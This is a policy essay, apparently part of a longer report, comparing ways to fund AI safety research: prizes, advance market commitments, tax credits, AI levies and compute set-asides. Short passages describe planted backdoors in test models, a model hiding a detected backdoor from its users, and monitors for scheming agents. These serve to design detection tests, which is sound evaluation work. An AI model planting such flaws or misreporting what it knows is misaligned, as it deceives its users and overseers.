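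An international laboratory would also be slow to set up. European scientists were discussing a joint physics laboratory by 1949, twelve countries established CERN in 1954, and its first accelerator started in 1957. An AI laboratory could rent computers instead of building accelerators, but governments would still have to agree on the location, the budget and who could see the results. They could begin sooner with a joint research team drawn from existing institutes. The British and American institutes have already worked together on attacks against AI agents. A treaty and a permanent site could follow if the team produced work that its members could not have done separately.

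## Can governments pay for results, or make companies pay?

Grants, institutes and laboratories cost money whether or not the research succeeds. A prize or an advance market commitment pays only for success, so it needs a test that is hard to cheat. Such a test is possible for finding behaviour that a referee has hidden in an AI model, but not for extracting everything a model has learned. Governments can also make AI companies pay. A 1 per cent levy on the $725 billion that four technology companies plan to invest in 2026 would raise $7.25 billion a year if their spending did not change. The field could not use that much, so a small fraction of that rate would be enough.

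### Prizes

In a prize competition, a funder announces a goal, a test and a sum of money. It does not have to guess which team will succeed, and it keeps the money if nobody does. The entrants take the risk instead. A team that expects to spend $2 million for a 10 per cent chance of winning needs a prize of at least $20 million to break even on average. Few small non-profits could risk losing $2 million, so prizes favour companies that already have researchers and chips.

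Funders can reduce this problem by paying teams that pass an early round. DARPA did so in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. Seven semi-finalists received $2 million each, and in August 2025 the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, so they knew what the systems should find. The competition was about cyber defence rather than technical AI safety, but a referee could plant faults in AI models too.

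Some prizes carry no money. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes a presidential medal for breakthroughs in AI safety, awarded to perhaps three organisations a year. Winners would have to publish some of their methods. He points to an American workplace safety scheme whose members have about half the usual injury rate, though this is weak evidence that recognition made them safer, because safer workplaces are more likely to join. Arbel also wants a public safety leaderboard and argues that companies cannot fake prestige. But companies might be able to climb the leaderboard just by building bigger models, since Ren and colleagues found that these tend to score better on some alignment benchmarks.

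### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a set standard. The best-known example was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, when pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards a vaccine, according to NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations*.

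The promise was meant to solve what economists call a hold-up problem. Once a company has paid to develop a vaccine and build a factory, a buyer can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will not invest. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows how an advance commitment removes the problem.

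Companies that took part agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return received a top-up on their early sales. The donors aimed for 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised a given share of those doses earned the same share of the $1.5 billion. For example, a company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the target, earned $225 million.

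*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that by 2020 companies had developed three vaccines under the scheme and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. That is about $2,100 of donors' money per life, excluding the ordinary price of the doses and assuming that none of these children would have been vaccinated otherwise. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews of the paper, recommends further checks on its estimates.

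The *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, written for Gavi, the alliance that ran the scheme, found that coverage was three to four times that of two other new vaccines at the same stage. But it also credited other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization, and concluded that the commitment alone could not explain the result.

The precedent is better evidence that such schemes increase supply than that they encourage invention. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of Médecins Sans Frontières, accepts that the scheme increased manufacturing capacity but argues that it did not speed up research, because a pneumococcal vaccine already existed. Most AI safety problems have no existing solution that only needs to be produced at scale. Kremer and colleagues also found that the best contract terms depend heavily on how far along a product's development is,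 so a government could not simply copy the vaccine contract.

A safety method also differs from a vaccine because copying software costs almost nothing. Once a team has published a good detector, nobody needs a subsidy for each copy, so a single prize makes more sense. An advance market commitment would suit independent audits of AI models, because each audit takes skilled staff. A government could promise $500,000 towards each of the first 200 audits that meet a set standard, for a total of $100 million, and auditors could hire people knowing they would have customers. The contracts should be short. The vaccine pilot ended in 2020 but its contracts run until 2029, according to Gavi, and an audit standard for AI would be out of date long before then.

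### Can a test decide who gets paid?

A prize for detecting hidden behaviour could use 200 copies of an open model. The referee would secretly train 100 of them to misbehave, for instance by adding a security flaw to any program they write for a particular company. To win, a team's method would have to identify at least 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag no more than five of the rest.

The test needs this many models because a mediocre method could pass a smaller test by luck. A method that detects 80 per cent of altered models has a 38 per cent chance of finding at least nine out of ten, but less than a 1 per cent chance of finding at least 90 out of 100. If ten teams entered with methods of this quality and their results were independent, at least one team would almost certainly find at least nine out of ten, but the chance that any team would find at least 90 out of 100 is about 6 per cent.

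The referee would also have to alter the models in several ways and keep some of those ways secret. Otherwise a team could win by detecting traces of the referee's training instead of the bad behaviour. Even a tool that won fairly might miss deception that nobody had planted, so the government would be buying something useful but should not accept a pass as proof that a company's model is honest.

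Eliciting latent knowledge is a much worse candidate for a prize. It means getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated it very important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much.

For example, a model might detect a back door in some code but tell its users that the code is safe, because they would have concluded that themselves. A referee could test a method on code with back doors that experts know about. But a method could pass this test just by making the model give the answers an expert would give, and then fail on code that no expert understands. The referee cannot mark the model's answers in those cases, which matter most.

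The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, held a competition on this problem in 2022. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 for promising ideas rather than a finished solution. A government could do the same, although this is closer to a small grant competition than to paying for results.

### Tax credits for safety research

A government that cannot specify the result it wants can try to change how much companies spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical model, finds that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but need public money. Audits and fines also raise safety investment and need no extra funds, but they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI.

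*AI Security Tax Incentive* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for companies that spend more on safety than they did the year before. To qualify, companies would have to publish their findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public risk-management policy. The credit would expire after ten years. The group argues that commercial pressure makes companies neglect safety, and cites OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team within a year.

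The cost to the government depends on whether the credit applies to all of a company's safety spending or only to the increase, which the proposal leaves open. If a company raises its safety spending from $100 million to $120 million, a credit on the increase costs $5 million. A credit on the whole amount costs $30 million, which is more than the $20 million of extra research.

The first version is cheaper but gives companies little reason to do more, because this year's spending becomes next year's baseline. A company that spends an extra $1 million on research receives $250,000 more in credit this year but $250,000 less next year, if it still qualifies. At a 10 per cent discount rate, the company gains only about $23,000. The federal research credit of 1981 had a similar fault, and Congress changed its baseline in 1989. A safety credit could avoid the problem by measuring every year's spending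 against the same starting year.

A bigger danger is that companies would relabel existing work as safety research. The credit would cover eight areas, including data privacy, bias and "human-AI collaboration", which companies already work on for commercial reasons. Arbel, who proposed a similar credit with the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen, replies that companies already have all the incentive they need to improve capabilities, so it would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. But a company could still claim the credit for product work it was already doing, such as RLHF.

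Arbel models his proposal on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for testing drugs for rare diseases. In the following decades, regulators approved hundreds of such drugs. The comparison supports his view that a credit can redirect money within rich companies. However, it is harder to check whether a training method is safety research than whether a disease is rare, which officials can do by counting patients.

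Axios (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation began lobbying Republicans in March 2025 to include its credit in that year's budget package. The law Congress passed in July did not include the credit, but it let companies deduct the cost of domestic research immediately, which helps capabilities research as much as safety research.

Arbel also suggests a tax credit for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate, perhaps 10 per cent of the price. This would reach foreign developers, since they would need the certificate to compete in the American market. But the credit would cost $10 billion a year if certified sales were $100 billion, and most of that would go to purchases that customers would have made anyway.

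*Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes raising some money for public safety research by taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers. Of the paper's proposals, this one would help researchers outside companies most, because universities and non-profits generally pay no income tax and cannot use a tax credit. But officials would first have to decide which developers are unsafe, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel hoped to avoid that kind of judgement by using incentives instead of regulation.

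### Matched funding and the AI Safety Fund

Matched funding adds public money to what a company or donor gives. The UK Research Partnership Investment Fund, for example, requires universities to raise at least £2 from private sources for every £1 of public money. Matching gives donors a reason to contribute and shows that someone else values the work. But it directs public money to subjects that companies like, so it is poorly suited to neglected research.

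Donated computing time makes matching terms harder to set. When the Alignment Project opened, Amazon Web Services offered it up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If a government matched £5 million in credits at list price, but they cost the company only £2 million to provide, the government would spend £5 million to attract a £2 million contribution. It could instead match only cash, or value credits at what they cost the company to provide.

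Companies can also pool their money voluntarily, as they did in the AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with just over $10 million. A later round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients included Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio, which tests whether agents could carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

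The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally managed the AI Safety Fund. *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), one of the fund's calls for proposals, promised that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not disqualify anyone. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, took over the fund. That makes the promise harder for outsiders to trust. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects and announced no new contributions when it took over. A 1 per cent levy would raise $7.25 billion a year, 725 times the fund's original $10 million.

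### A levy on AI spending

At $500,000 per researcher, the $7.25 billion raised by a 1 per cent levy would pay for 14,500 people, in a field that had about 600 in 2025. A levy of 0.04 per cent would raise $290 million, about three times the combined annual budgets of the British and American AI safety institutes. The owner of a $1 billion data centre would pay $400,000, too little to justify building it in another country or to raise customers' prices noticeably. At 1 per cent the owner would pay $10 million, and relocation and higher prices would be greater concerns. If a tenth of the investment moved abroad, revenue would fall to about $6.5 billion.

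Governments could also tax things other than capital spending. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation. The table compares five options, based mainly on *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026).

| What the levy applies to | Who pays first | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in data centres | Cloud companies | Build abroad |
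| Purchases of cloud computing | AI developers and other customers | Build private data centres |
| Data centres' electricity | Data centre operators | Move to another state or country |
| Use of AI services | Customers, through the seller | Run a model in-house |
| Profits above a set level | The most profitable companies | Reorganise the business |

A cloud company would probably pass some of a levy on to AI developers, who would pass some of it on to their users. A tax on AI services is harder to escape by moving, because the customers stay where they are. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes such a tax, a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. But it would not cover the computing used to train models, so a company that trained a dangerous system and never sold it would pay nothing.

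Companies would try to avoid a tax on AI spending by labelling it as something else, the reverse of the relabelling that a tax credit encourages. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing things that meters or invoices already record, such as electricity, or treating a company as an AI business if it advertises itself as one. Electricity use is a more reliable measure than advertising, although data centres also run ordinary websites.

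A tax on computing could also change how much safety research companies do. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models identical developers who buy computing for both safety and performance. Cheaper computing makes them safer only if safety improves faster than performance when they spend more on both. If safety improves more slowly, a tax could help in the model by making computing more expensive. A levy of 0.04 per cent would have almost no effect either way.

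Few of the AI taxes proposed in the United States would pay for safety research. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren want to use the revenue to help workers, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing AI companies to fund a basic income. An opinion article in The Asset lists safety research among many possible uses of an AI tax. Safety researchers would therefore have to compete with much larger groups for the revenue, unless the law reserved a share for them.

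Faivre and Cen argue that a levy could provide steadier funding for AI oversight than yearly appropriations. They add that Congress can pass a tax by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Four older charges on industry

American regulators already collect large sums from the industries they oversee, and gas customers once paid for a research institute.

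| Charge | Who pays or paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulator's fees | Owners of reactors and other licence holders | Over $5M a year per operating reactor |
| Drug-approval fees | Drug companies | About $4.3M per full application, fiscal 2025 |
| Tobacco fees | Manufacturers and importers | $712M a year in total |
| Gas Research Institute charge | Gas customers, through pipeline companies | About $200M a year at its height |

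The nuclear regulator must recover nearly all of its budget from fees, but Congress still sets that budget each year. A fee therefore saves taxpayers money without guaranteeing that an agency can spend more. Congress requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep up its ordinary spending on drug reviews so that drug fees do not replace it. An AI levy would need a similar rule to stop legislators from cutting grants by the amount the levy raised.

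Drug fees also show how payers gain influence. Every five years the FDA negotiates the fees with the industry, along with targets for how quickly it will review drugs. If AI companies negotiated a safety levy this way, they might ask for research that helps them launch products sooner.

Companies cannot avoid the tobacco fee by moving factories abroad, because the law fixes the total and divides it according to each company's share of the American market. But the fee applies only to the kinds of product listed in the law. E-cigarettes are not on the list, so their makers pay no fee, even though the FDA regulates e-cigarettes. A law that taxed "large language models" could similarly become obsolete if companies switched to other kinds of AI.

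The Gas Research Institute is the closest precedent, because its charge paid for research. From the late 1970s, interstate pipeline companies added a small charge to the price of gas, at most about 1.5 cents per thousand cubic feet. The gas industry ran the institute, but federal regulators had to approve its research plan and budget. The arrangement weakened when gas markets became more competitive and pipelines that collected the charge risked losing customers to suppliers that did not. Regulators agreed to phase out the charge, and it ended in 2004. An AI levy would have the same weakness if it covered some providers and not their competitors.

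### A legal minimum for safety research

A government could instead make companies do the research themselves, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggested when they asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies set aside a minimum share of their computing power, starting at about 5 per cent and rising to about 25 per cent. They could use it for their own safety research or donate it to non-profits. For a company that spends $20 billion a year on computing, 25 per cent is $5 billion, more than twice what all philanthropies may give to AI safety in 2026.

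Of these proposals, the project best guards against companies relabelling capabilities research as safety research. Companies would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from the computing set aside for safety, so an auditor could check that they had published without judging whether each experiment was really about safety. A company that used its safety share for capabilities research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its rivals.

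But companies would not want to use their most valuable code in published experiments, so they might learn less from the research about their real products. And if a company published a capability advance, every developer could use it. The project therefore recommends starting with a share so low that it would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it only if useful safety research follows.

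The proposal is meant mainly to slow AI progress, not just to fund safety research. It would also require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing to serve outside customers. With 25 per cent going to safety, that would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Companies would have a strong reason to move their research abroad unless the law also covered their computers there.

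Gan examines whether the computing for extra safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capabilities research delays both better models and the day when companies can switch that computing from development to serving customers. In the model's main case, customers lose less from the first option if they would eventually receive at least 63.5 per cent of all computing, and less from the second if their share would be smaller. Gan cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of computing spending went on things other than serving paying customers. On those figures, customers would lose less if the computing came from capabilities research.

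### Buying only safer systems

As customers, governments can also refuse to buy AI systems that fail a safety test. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies with good safety records priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. A procurement rule applies to any company that wants the contract, wherever it is based, and needs no new tax. The government would pay for the extra safety work through higher prices.

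The United States already uses its purchasing power this way, though for a different purpose. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The government could impose a safety requirement through the same process, but the order also shows that a president can use it to impose political preferences.

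A procurement rule works only if companies want the contracts enough to comply. That same month, the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company would probably run a $2 million test to keep a contract of that size, but it might give up the contract rather than delay a major model by six months. The purchasing agency can also lose interest in safety if it badly wants a particular system. The government should therefore let an institute such as CAISI set the test and publish the result, so that the agency cannot quietly lower the standard.
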